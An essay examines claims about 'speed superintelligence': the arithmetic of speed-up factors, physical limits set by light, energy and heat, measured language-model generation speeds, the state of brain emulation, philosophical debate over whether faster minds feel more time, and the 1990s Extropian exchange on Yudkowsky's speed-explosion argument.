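In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. The blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints the main passage. According to the passage, an upload running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is right. At those speeds, a ten-hour book would take 3.6 seconds, a four-hour afternoon would hold four and a half years of unbroken work, and a thousand years of work would take 8.8 hours.

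Bostrom writes that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could watch a dropped teacup descend for several hours, but this is an overestimate. A cup dropped from someone's hand falls for about half a second, which would seem like about 80 minutes to such a mind. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is more restrained. He asked what speed would be profitable for an "em", his short name for an emulation or upload, given that over a wide range a mind twice as fast costs about twice as much to run. He expected a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person. He thought the whole era of ems might last only a year or two on the human calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

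| Speed-up factor | A subjective year takes | One second holds | One week holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 192 years |
| 1 million | 31.6 seconds | 11.6 days | 19,200 years |
| 10 million | 3.2 seconds | 116 days | 192,000 years |
| 1 billion | 0.03 seconds | 32 years | 19 million years |
| 32 trillion | a millionth of a second | 1 million years | 600 billion years |

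At a million-fold speedup, a million subjective years take one year. Fitting them into one second would require a speedup 31.6 million times greater, although the two claims sound similar. In 2001, Yudkowsky mistakenly put a billion years into five minutes, which is more than three million years per second.

### How far light can get

The speed of light gives a simple test of which speed-up factors are plausible. If the basic step of thought takes ten milliseconds, the gap between spikes in a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, then a sped-up machine must complete each step in ten milliseconds divided by the speed-up factor. Parts of the machine that are further apart than light can travel in that time cannot affect each other within one step.

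At a million-fold speedup, the step shrinks to ten billionths of a second, in which light travels three metres. A brain is about 15 centimetres wide, so light could easily cross it in one step. Above a speedup of about 20 million, light could no longer cross a brain-sized machine in one step. At a billion-fold, light covers only three millimetres per step, so the whole mind would have to be about the size of a lentil.

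At a speedup of 32 trillion, a step lasts about 3 × 10^-16 seconds. In that time light travels a tenth of a micrometre, about the width of a flu virus. A cube of diamond that wide contains fewer than 200 million atoms. A human brain has about 8 × 10^14 synapses, so each atom would have to replace more than four million synapses.

The test is arguably too strict, because a brain does not send signals from end to end at every step, and its slowest nerve fibres would need half a second to cross it. But suppose engineers could do the impossible and build each synapse from a single atom. The machine would still be about 17 micrometres wide, and light would take 1.7 subjective seconds to cross it. A signal can cross a human brain in a few thousandths of a second, so the fast mind would take hundreds of times longer than ours, in its own time, to send a signal from one side to the other.

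Real chips fall well short of these limits. In a reply to the researcher Ege Erdil's forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), an AI hardware engineer wrote that it was already possible to run a network about a million times faster than a brain, at great expense, by giving every connection its own multiplying circuit. Another participant calculated that 10^15 of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres at the density of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the thousand steps a second that the engineer had assumed for the brain.

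The engineer answered that nobody would build it as a single sheet. The circuits would sit on perhaps ten thousand chips joined by optical links, with clusters of chips handling one layer of the network at a time. The other participant suspected that the delay would be about the same. Stacking the circuits into a block would shorten the distances, but heat would have to travel further to escape.

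### Energy and heat

Speed takes energy, whatever the machine is made of. The physicist Seth Lloyd set out the rule in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. A computer with energy *E* to spread over its switches can perform at most this many operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds:

operations per second ≤ 2*E* / πħ

A switch that acts once in 3 × 10^-16 seconds therefore needs at least 5 × 10^-19 joules, about the energy that holds two atoms together in a molecule. That might just be workable. But if each neural step takes a thousand operations one after another, each operation needs a thousand times as much energy, equal to that of an X-ray photon. No switch made of ordinary matter could work this way, because that much energy would break its bonds. At a million-fold speedup, the minimum energy under the same rule is less than the thermal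 energy of molecules at room temperature.

Lloyd's rule concerns the energy a computer must hold, which it need not lose as heat. Landauer's limit is the minimum heat a computer must give off whenever it erases one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that switching in a modern computer takes about 10^-17 joules, or some 3,500 times the limit, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits of this kind as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

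The brain runs on about 20 watts. An equally efficient machine would need 20 megawatts to run a million times faster and 20 gigawatts to run a billion times faster. Twenty gigawatts is the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors, and the lentil would have to shed all of it as heat. Current chips are less efficient than brains. Erdil estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 does on 700 watts. At that efficiency, Drexler's coffee mug would need 700 megawatts.

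How much better could engineers do? That depends on how many bits a brain really has to erase, and Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, shows how little anyone knows about it. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had written a technical plan for brain emulation with Bostrom, tried two methods. If a computer had to solve the standard equations for the electrical behaviour of a nerve cell at every synapse, the brain would already be within a factor of about 17 of Landauer's limit. But a study of a much simpler model neuron found that about one bit is lost per neuron with each spike. By that reckoning the brain wastes about a hundred billion times more energy than it must. (Sandberg used a value for the limit that is less than half the right one. Correcting it brings the 17 down to about 7 and barely affects the other figure.)

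The low estimate is the most favourable to the extreme claim. A mind that erases 10^11 bits a second at human speed would give off only about ten kilowatts of heat at 32 trillion times human speed, about as much as a few ovens. However, that heat would have to escape from the machine 17 micrometres wide, so each square metre of its surface would give off about ninety thousand times as much heat as a square metre of the Sun's surface.

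Reversible computing, in which a computer never erases anything, avoids Landauer's limit. It is a real possibility, but Sandberg notes that correcting errors still takes energy. He expects computing to keep using a lot of energy unless the machines are extremely slow and cold, which would make them of little use for running a fast mind.

Energy arguments can mislead sceptics as well as enthusiasts. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss calculated that a computer with the power of a human mind would need more than ten terawatts, about half of humanity's power use, and that engineers would need 120 years to get this down to the level of the brain. Sandberg replied that the calculation implied 4 × 10^20 operations a second for a brain, which is more than most estimates, and that the energy per operation had been halving about every 1.6 years, rather than every three. The faster halving alone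 would cut Krauss's 120 years to 63. Sandberg's general complaint, which applies equally to the optimists' figures, was that anyone who first assumes how many operations a brain performs can get any answer they like.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

Running 32 trillion minds at human speed for one second also produces a million subjective years in total, the same as running one mind at 32 trillion times human speed. Heat and the speed of light no longer prevent it, because the minds can spread out.

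Power is then the obstacle. At 20 watts each, 32 trillion minds would draw about 630 terawatts, some thirty times humanity's total power use. On hardware that draws as much power as the H100, they would need about a thousand times humanity's total. Delivering the energy in one second would be harder than paying for it. One second at 630 terawatts is 175 million kilowatt-hours, the same amount a single brain would use in a million years, and would cost about 17.5 million dollars at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

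A mixture would also work. About 32 million minds, each running a million times faster than a person, would add up to the same total and draw the same power, but each would have only eleven and a half days to think instead of a million years.

Speeding up one mind helps with different tasks than adding more minds. If 32 trillion people each spent one second checking a line of text for misprints, they could check every book ever printed many times over. If the same people had one second to prove a theorem in which every step depends on the one before, each would have time only for a first impression. A long proof, an education or a change of mind requires one person to think through a sequence of thoughts, and more people can shorten it only by taking over the parts that don't depend on each other.

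So a forecast that gives only a total of subjective years is incomplete, because the total could describe one very old mind or a very large number of very young ones. Whether the one fast mind would feel its time as long is a separate question.

### What the measurements of real models show

In his post, Erdil argues against the idea that AI already thinks millions of times faster than people because its chips tick billions of times a second. One tick of an AI chip lasts about a billionth of a second, but no useful piece of thinking happens in one tick. Just fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A language model works by multiplying large grids of numbers, and a multiplication big enough to use the chip well takes about 100 microseconds, or 100,000 ticks. A typical model must do about 200 of these in a row to produce one token, a chunk of text that averages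 about three-quarters of an English word. That comes to 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second.

A chip can serve many users at once in those 20 milliseconds, which is why AI companies can produce text on an enormous scale. But each token depends on the ones before it, so no single text can be generated faster, and here too it is easier to increase the number of texts than the speed of each.

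More specialised hardware is faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, cites a test in which Cerebras chips ran a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second. That was 2025 technology, so at least that speed was possible in 2026.

| | Words per second | Compared with silent reading | Compared with fast typing |
|---|---|---|---|
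| Person typing quickly | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Person reading silently | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Model at 50 tokens a second | about 38 | 9 times | 38 times |
| Model at 1,500 tokens a second | about 1,100 | 280 times | 1,100 times |

Writing a thousand times faster than a typist doesn't make a model equivalent to Hanson's typical em, because the table compares writing speed and leaves out how much thinking goes into the words. Similarly, a computer multiplies whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person, but that doesn't make it a human mind sped up ten billion times.

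A fairer comparison would time a person and a model on the same task, to the same standard. Suppose a mathematician solves a problem in four hours, and a model solves it after writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, the model takes 33 minutes and is about seven times faster. At 1,500 tokens a second, it takes about a minute and is more than two hundred times faster. If the model needs ten times as many tokens, the speed-up falls by a factor of ten, and if it never finds the answer, there is no speed-up. Because the speed-up depends on the task and the hardware, no single number describes the model.

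Speed also trades off against quality. A model with fewer layers answers faster but tends to answer worse, which is one reason the fastest model on sale is seldom the best.

Chess is a counterexample to one reader of Erdil's post's claim that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people do. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had vastly more time than they did. Ordinary computers later became fast enough to beat the best players at normal speeds. People tend to forget the slow stage because they date the success from when the machine becomes convenient.

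Branwen lists ways to shorten a task that took the Cerebras chips 1.5 seconds, such as training smaller models to copy larger ones, building a model's weights permanently into a chip, and inventing programming languages that need fewer tokens. He would not be surprised if all of them together cut the time to ten milliseconds, another factor of 150. Part of that speedup would come from writing fewer tokens rather than generating them faster, but he is right that human speed is not a natural limit for machines.

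Yudkowsky and Soares make a bolder claim on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they give a speedup of 10,000 times. They compare transistors that switch a billion times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second, a ratio of ten million. They reduce this to ten thousand by allowing a thousand consecutive transistor operations for every spike. They consider that allowance very generous, but it covers only passing a spike along, and they merely expect that deciding whether to spike would fit within it too. They say this speedup is possible on hardware that already existed in 2025.

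This is hard to reconcile with Erdil's account of what such hardware does, unless "hardware" means only the transistors. A chip that shares its circuits among billions of connections spends most of its time moving numbers. To reach a ten-thousandfold speedup, engineers would have to give the neurons their own circuits, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the simplest such machine could not learn, because its rules would be fixed in the wiring. Drexler met the same problem in 1986 and proposed that assemblers do the rewiring. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate is reasonable as a claim about what physics allows, but it has little bearing on the AI systems people can use now.

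### The state of brain emulation

The speed-up factor makes the most literal sense for an upload, since the faster and slower minds would be the same mind. Nobody has made an upload, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem.

They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation also gives them for the same internal reasons. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Speeding up the language model would produce a faster imitation of her diary.

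To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its activity, and build a working model from both. The only adult animals with complete wiring diagrams are a tiny worm and the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre and about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, less than a millionth of a human brain. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, people had fully checked the tracing of 104.

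The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm project cost 16,500 dollars per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about 100 dollars per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost 8.6 trillion dollars, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. The raw images of a human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

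Recording neurons' activity is further behind than mapping them, and money may not solve that. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The closest attempts reached about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, usually too slowly to catch single spikes. Researchers can take as long as they like to map dead tissue, but they have to record from a living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at this level to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

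Still, the models have made progress. Simulated worms reproduce some simple behaviours in simulated bodies, and models that use the fly's wiring diagram have correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring, so these runs tested the hardware and did not copy anyone's brain.

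Hardware estimates for a mouse brain suggest that speeding up an upload would be harder than Yudkowsky made it sound in 1999. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one modern AI chip can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain in real time. But the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the largest chips they considered hold 288 gigabytes, so engineers would have to split it across at least four chips. The chips would then spend much of their time passing signals to each other, and running the model a thousand times faster would require passing those signals a thousand times faster too.

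## Would a mind run a million times faster feel a million times more time?

Suppose engineers overcame these obstacles and ran an upload a million times faster than a human brain, and the upload spent one minute of clock time in pain. Writers who forecast vast amounts of subjective bliss or torment would multiply that minute by the speed-up and count a million minutes, or 1.9 years, of pain. They would be right only if the upload is conscious, the pain's felt duration (how long it seems to the upload) grows in proportion to the upload's speed, and felt duration is what makes a longer pain worse.

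### Is the fast mind conscious?

A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person but presumably feels nothing, so speed alone probably isn't enough for experience. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively assume that consciousness depends on the right kind of computation and not on living tissue, so that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The philosopher John Searle, whose view they reject, argued in 1980 that a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.

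No experiment can yet settle the question. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, philosophers and forecasters about whether computers could have experiences. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that a computer system could in principle have them, a 20 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2030, and a 65 percent chance by 2100. They warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took the idea seriously.

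The respondents thought brain simulations were the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected AI systems that learn from data to be the first that are. Unlike uploads, those systems have no single speed-up factor. Most respondents doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times a person's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare in the first ten years.

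### Does felt duration grow with speed?

The best argument that a faster mind would feel more time is a thought experiment in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics. Suppose every process in a man's brain slowed down while you were talking to him. If his experience continued at its old speed, he would seem to hear the end of your question before you had asked it. That is absurd, so his experience must slow down with the processes that produce it. By the same reasoning, it must speed up when they do.

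This is a good argument about the pace of experience. It implies that an upload running a million times faster would get through a minute's worth of thoughts and sensations in 60 microseconds, but it doesn't establish how long those microseconds would seem to the upload.

Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, November 2025) that each mind perceives the world in the way that is normal for it. Time would therefore seem neither fast nor slow to a fast upload, so "a million times more time" cannot mean a feeling that time is dragging. To compare minds, Mogensen instead proposes that researchers find out what changes inside a person when time seems to slow down, then check whether other minds differ from ours permanently in that respect.

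He also separates felt duration from judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed. A woman who is in pain for six minutes may believe for the rest of her life that the pain lasted five, but the mistake doesn't make her better off.

Most psychological studies of time measure judged duration. The few that measure how fast time seems to pass suggest that the two are different. In experiments that Mogensen cites, people's reports of time dragging or flying were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to half a minute. In the earlier working paper, Mogensen (2023) adds that people with depression often feel that time passes slowly, yet their estimates of duration do not differ significantly from other people's. Pain, however, makes time drag and also lengthens people's estimates.

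The most dramatic reports of time slowing down come from accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. *Subjective Duration*, a 2013 draft paper by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, describes an attempt to test such reports. Chess Stetson and colleagues asked volunteers to jump from a raised platform while watching a display that alternated between images slightly too fast for a calm person to make out. If fear slowed experience like slow-motion film, the volunteers should have been able to see the separate images. They could not, although they judged afterwards that their falls had lasted much longer than other people's.

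Animals offer a different kind of evidence. The flicker-fusion rate, the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady, varies a good deal between species.

| Observer | Flicker-fusion rate (flashes a second) | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | 0.2 times |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 times |
| Person | 60 | 1 |
| Chicken | 87 | 1.5 times |
| Pied flycatcher, a small bird | 146 | 2.4 times |
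| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200 to 350 | 3 to 6 times |
| Upload at a million times human speed (calculated) | 60 million | 1 million times |

Some insects also react quickly. An assassin fly needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while the light-sensitive cells in a human eye take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain.

In 2020 Jason Schukraft, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed thirteen possible measures of this kind. He estimated a chance of about 70 percent that species differ in their experience of time in morally significant ways. He counted a difference as significant if some animals, for at least half of their waking lives, have experiences at least twice as fast as some others. He thought songbirds and honeybees might live through two to ten times as many subjective moments a second as people.

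Schukraft was cautious about how much such measures show. Animals process a lot of information unconsciously, as people do when they pull a hand off a hot stove before it hurts. Lee notes that human hearing detects much finer differences in time than vision does, yet time does not seem to pass more slowly in hearing than in vision. Closing your eyes shuts out most incoming information, but it doesn't make time seem to speed up.

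Even if Schukraft is right, his evidence does not help much with an upload running at a million times human speed. He estimated that the rate of subjective experience varies among animals by no more than a factor of a hundred, with people near the middle, so the highest rate would be roughly ten times ours. The upload would be a hundred thousand times faster than that.

A frightened driver's thoughts speed up while the road does not, and that mismatch may be why the road seems slow. An upload would notice no such mismatch in a virtual world that ran at the same speed as its thoughts. A flicker test could not show whether the upload felt more time, either. A faithful copy of human vision, run a million times faster, would stop detecting flicker at 60 million flashes a second whether or not it felt anything, just as a high-speed camera can record flicker that nobody sees.

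### Does felt duration matter morally?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. They write that when the length of an experience matters in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They "formulate (but do not argue for)" the principle.

They think subjective duration changes only when the mind itself runs faster or slower. A stimulant can make thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed, but they think it probably leaves the basic speed of the brain's computations about the same, so they count the effect as a distorted perception of time rather than a change in subjective duration.

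The alternative is to measure experiences by the clock. If a pain has a constant intensity, the two views give these amounts:

clock view: intensity × clock time

subjective view: intensity × clock time × speed-up factor

The upload's minute of pain therefore counts as one minute on the clock view and as 1.9 years on the subjective view. A doctor might have to choose between preventing that minute and sparing a person a week of equally intense pain. The person's week is about 10,000 times worse on the clock view, but the upload's minute is about 99 times worse on the subjective view.

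Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask the same question about punishment. A judge who sentenced an upload to four years in prison would have to decide whether that meant clock time or subjective time. If the upload ran a thousand times faster than a person, four years of clock time would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in a day and a half.

The simplest argument for the subjective view is in Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020). Its premise is that if two experiences are exactly alike for the people who have them, they are equally good or bad. Five minutes of pain that feels like ten is therefore as bad as ten minutes that feels like ten. Lee makes a similar appeal to common sense. If you had to spend an hour in pain, and the pain would be equally intense whether or not a doctor doubled the speed of your brain, you would presumably choose to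 keep your brain at its normal speed.

Mogensen replies that the argument depends on what "feels like ten minutes" means. He takes two theories of felt duration that he finds plausible and asks whether what each describes is worth caring about.

According to the cognitivist theory, an event seems long when a person has many conscious thoughts during it. This would explain the student in the car. But suppose two people have equally intense headaches for an hour, and one of them thinks faster. Mogensen sees no reason why her hour should be worse merely because of that. Her thoughts could make it worse in other ways, for example by making her panic and intensifying the pain, but then the two headaches would no longer be equally intense.

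The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defends the quantum theory, which holds that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event seems longer when it fills more frames. There is some evidence for frames, though scientists dispute it. People watching a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wagon wheels do in films.

Mogensen argues that twice as many frames of pain are not obviously twice as bad. A mind could have continuous experience, with no frames at all. If such a mind had one unbroken experience each time it was awake, and we judged its pain by the number of experiences, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second. So we need some further reason to think the number of frames matters, and Mogensen considers two.

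One possibility is that a mind with more frames would notice brief peaks of pain that a slower mind blurs together. Suppose a pain switches rapidly and evenly between intensities of 2 and 8, and badness rises with the square of intensity. A mind that felt each level would suffer an average badness of 34, while a mind that felt only the blurred intensity of 5 would suffer 25. This would make some pains worse, but it wouldn't affect a steady pain.

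The other possible reason is that there are gaps between frames in which a person feels nothing. If frames came more often and each lasted as long as before, pain would fill more of the time. Write *x* for the length of a frame and *y* for the length of the gap after it. Closing every gap would multiply the pain by

1 + *y*/*x*

and nothing could multiply it further. If frames and gaps were equally long, the most that extra frames could do would be to double the pain. For a millionfold increase, a person would have to be conscious for only a millionth of ordinary life, which is about a twentieth of a second in a sixteen-hour day. Mogensen adds that this explanation really supports the clock view, because what makes the pain worse is that it fills more clock time.

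The limit depends on each frame taking up some time. The thesis credits Michael St. Jules with the point that if frames were instantaneous, their number could grow without limit, and the badness could grow with it. Its author thinks instantaneous frames are unlikely.

Mogensen does not claim to have ruled out every theory, and he invites his opponents to produce a better one. His examples also differ from the upload. When he asks whether racing thoughts make a headache worse, he imagines the headache staying the same while the thoughts speed up, but in the upload the processes that produce the pain would speed up too. Someone could therefore agree with him about racing thoughts and still believe that speeding up the pain itself would mean more pain.

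### The argument from digital copies

Many people find the subjective view convincing because of a thought experiment about copies. In Mogensen's version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, from birth to death. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her whole life on several computers. One simulation takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but all carry out the same computation. If the simulations are conscious, none can tell how fast its computer runs. It seems to follow that their lives are equally good as far as feelings go, and so that clock time doesn't matter.

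Mogensen first attacks the idea that lives that feel the same must be worth the same. To say that two experiences feel the same throughout, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other. If we match them by the clock, the copies feel different, since after half an hour one Simone is middle-aged and another is a newborn. If we match them by subjective time, we assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

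We might instead say that any one-to-one matching is enough. Mogensen then imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a perfectly steady pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in another. Every moment *t* in the first case matches the moment 2*t* in the second, and the mind can never tell which case it is in, yet two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

This example refutes the principle, but not necessarily the subjective view. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, it does twice as much processing in two seconds as in one, so the subjective view also implies that the longer pain is worse. Simone's copies, by contrast, all do the same amount of processing, and a defender can say that this is the relevant similarity between them.

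Mogensen's second reply addresses that defence. The standard mathematical model of a computer describes which steps happen and in what order, but not how long they take. He argues that this is a known gap in the model, not a reason to think that time is irrelevant to experience, which unfolds in time like everything else in the physical world. He is right that we shouldn't draw a moral conclusion from a mathematical convenience. But the gap in the model doesn't show that duration matters morally, either.

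The clock view also has strange consequences. Suppose a program simulates one minute of agony in real time. On the clock view, running it on a computer a million times faster would reduce the harm to a millionth, and slowing it down to take a thousand years would make the harm more than 500 million times worse.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a still harder question from Derek Shiller. If someone stops a computer partway through an experience and restarts it a thousand years later, did the experience last a thousand years, or was there a gap in which nobody felt anything? Suppose there was a gap. A computer can run slowly by waiting longer between steps, and if the subject feels nothing during these short waits either, the slow run contains no more conscious time than the fast one. The clock view then gives the same answer as the subjective view. A defender of the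 clock view could reply that the experience continues through a short wait but not a long one, but would then have to explain the difference.

### Does more experience happen in a faster mind?

Bostrom and Shulman think so. They hold that a computer running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of subjective experience. On this view, a mind that runs twice as fast has twice as much experience in an hour. The thesis argues for this claim, which Bostrom and Shulman state flatly without argument.

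The thesis borrows an example from the television comedy *Rick and Morty*, in which a customer at an arcade plays a game called Roy and lives through a man's entire life in a few minutes. If you woke up and found that your own life had been such a game, it would be hard to accept that your friendships, work and grief had amounted to only a few minutes of feeling. But you would react the same way if the machine had only given you false memories of those decades, and the thesis admits that it is hard to say what makes the two cases different.

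Its proposed answer is that wellbeing matters because it happens to somebody. We should therefore measure it by how much of the subject's mental life it fills, and not by how much of the universe's time. In mathematical terms, the total is

∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

where *E*(*t*) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time *t*, and *T*′(*t*) is how fast the subject's mind is running at that moment. The clock view leaves out *T*′, which is the same as setting it to 1 for every mind. For the millionfold upload it would be 1,000,000.

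The thesis also compares pain to things scientists already measure in the brain. A brain that runs twice as fast uses the same amount of a hormone in half the time. If researchers took snapshots at regular intervals and added up the hormone in each, they would wrongly find more of it in the slower brain. The clock view adds up pain the same way.

This comparison helps if pain is something a brain uses up, like a hormone, but pain may instead be a condition a person is in, like a fever. A two-day fever is longer than a one-day fever, however busy the patients' cells are. Mogensen similarly objected that people may be their feelings as much as their thoughts, so faster thinking would not mean there was more of the person to suffer. The thesis concedes that this is a credible alternative.

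Both views may rely too heavily on the idea that pain comes in amounts. Lee argues that an experience has no intrinsic felt length, and that we only get an impression of its length by looking back. He accepts that this makes it puzzling even to compare five minutes of steady pain with fifteen, and that theories which add up pleasure and pain may need rethinking. In the working paper, Mogensen also gives some credence to the idea that neither clock time nor felt duration matters fundamentally.

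Mogensen puts the chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways at 10 to 30 percent, against Schukraft's 70. His estimate is lower mainly because he doubts that such differences matter morally, not because he doubts that they exist. Someone who gave the subjective view a 10 percent chance, and weighted each view by its probability, would still count the upload's minute of pain as about 69 days. Someone who rejects averaging rival moral theories, and finds the clock view more likely, would count it as a minute.

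## Would faster thinking bring equally fast progress?

An upload that ran a million times faster than a brain would do a million days of thinking in a day, but not necessarily a million days of research. Researchers also grow cells, order parts and wait for other people, and thinking faster doesn't speed up any of this. The best-known argument that progress would speed up as much as thinking comes from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay Yudkowsky published in 1996. He left out these delays, and including them changes the result a good deal.

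### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list, introduced the essay as an attempt to make readers grasp how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. The part people remember is a short calculation. Engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that AIs as capable as those engineers take over the job, and that they run on the computers they design. They spend two years on the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one year, the next into six months, and so on:

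2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. After *n* doublings, 4/2^*n* years remain. The AIs reach a thousand times their original speed about a day and a half before the end, and they reach a million times, Drexler's figure for an electronic brain, two minutes before it. At four years their speed is infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

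The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985, before Yudkowsky. Chalmers calls it a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could improve in either speed or intelligence without improving in the other. If each generation were twice as fast and also 10 percent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

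Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity. On the strict test described earlier, the limit is a speed-up of about 20 million, above which light could not cross a brain-sized machine in one step of thought. The AIs would reach that speed only six seconds before the end of the four years, so the limit would make little difference to people living through them.

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) points out that if Yudkowsky's argument is valid, Moore's Law implies its own breakdown, through a huge acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. But if everything in a virtual world sped up together, a doubling would still take two years by the inhabitants' clocks. People outside would see the acceleration but would soon be unable to follow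 it. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

Hanson had objected to a shorter version of the calculation the day before Yudkowsky announced the essay. Computer power is not the same as smartness, Hanson wrote, and showing that it doubles every two *subjective* years would take a more detailed argument. The calculation depends on that step, which holds only if the AIs' thinking is the only limit on how fast doublings happen and every doubling takes the same amount of thinking.

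### The exchange of September 1998

Hanson returned to the subject two years later, when the Extropians were debating Vinge's ideas. Hal Finney, a programmer, and colleagues had been arguing since 7 September about whether progress depends on the speed of thought. Hanson saw little historical evidence that it does. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and processors had become far faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney replied that computers still supplied too little of the world's thinking to make a difference, but would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its current rate, even an economy that ran on it would double only every two years or so, which might not be fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

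By then Yudkowsky was less happy with his essay. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he "got large chunks of it wrong", although the mistake he described was his confidence that superintelligent machines would keep people alive. On 17 September he called the argument from Moore's Law "specious", unless it came from a computing researcher who could explain exactly how engineers would reach a given level.

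The next day Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this over about six hours. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked Yudkowsky to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining". He also objected to talk of minds with a billion times a human's raw power, since computers were already that much faster at arithmetic. He proposed measuring a thinker by the income it could earn from solving real problems.

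Half an hour later, in a separate post, Hanson called the recursion in the essay the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, and asked whose thinking was supposed to set the pace of computer improvement. He argued that it could not be everybody's, because for most of history the population grew while computers did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast they improved. If Yudkowsky meant only the people who worked on computer hardware, their numbers had been rising for half a century without a proportional drop in the doubling time. Hanson doubted that hiring twice as many of them the next year would halve the doubling time, and asked whether anyone had figures.

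Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected to Yudkowsky's description of the engineers as "constant, unenhanced minds". The engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and Sullivan doubted that anyone could have built the current chips without the earlier ones. So the feedback loop had been running for decades and had produced steady exponential growth. He did not see why the next step should be explosive.

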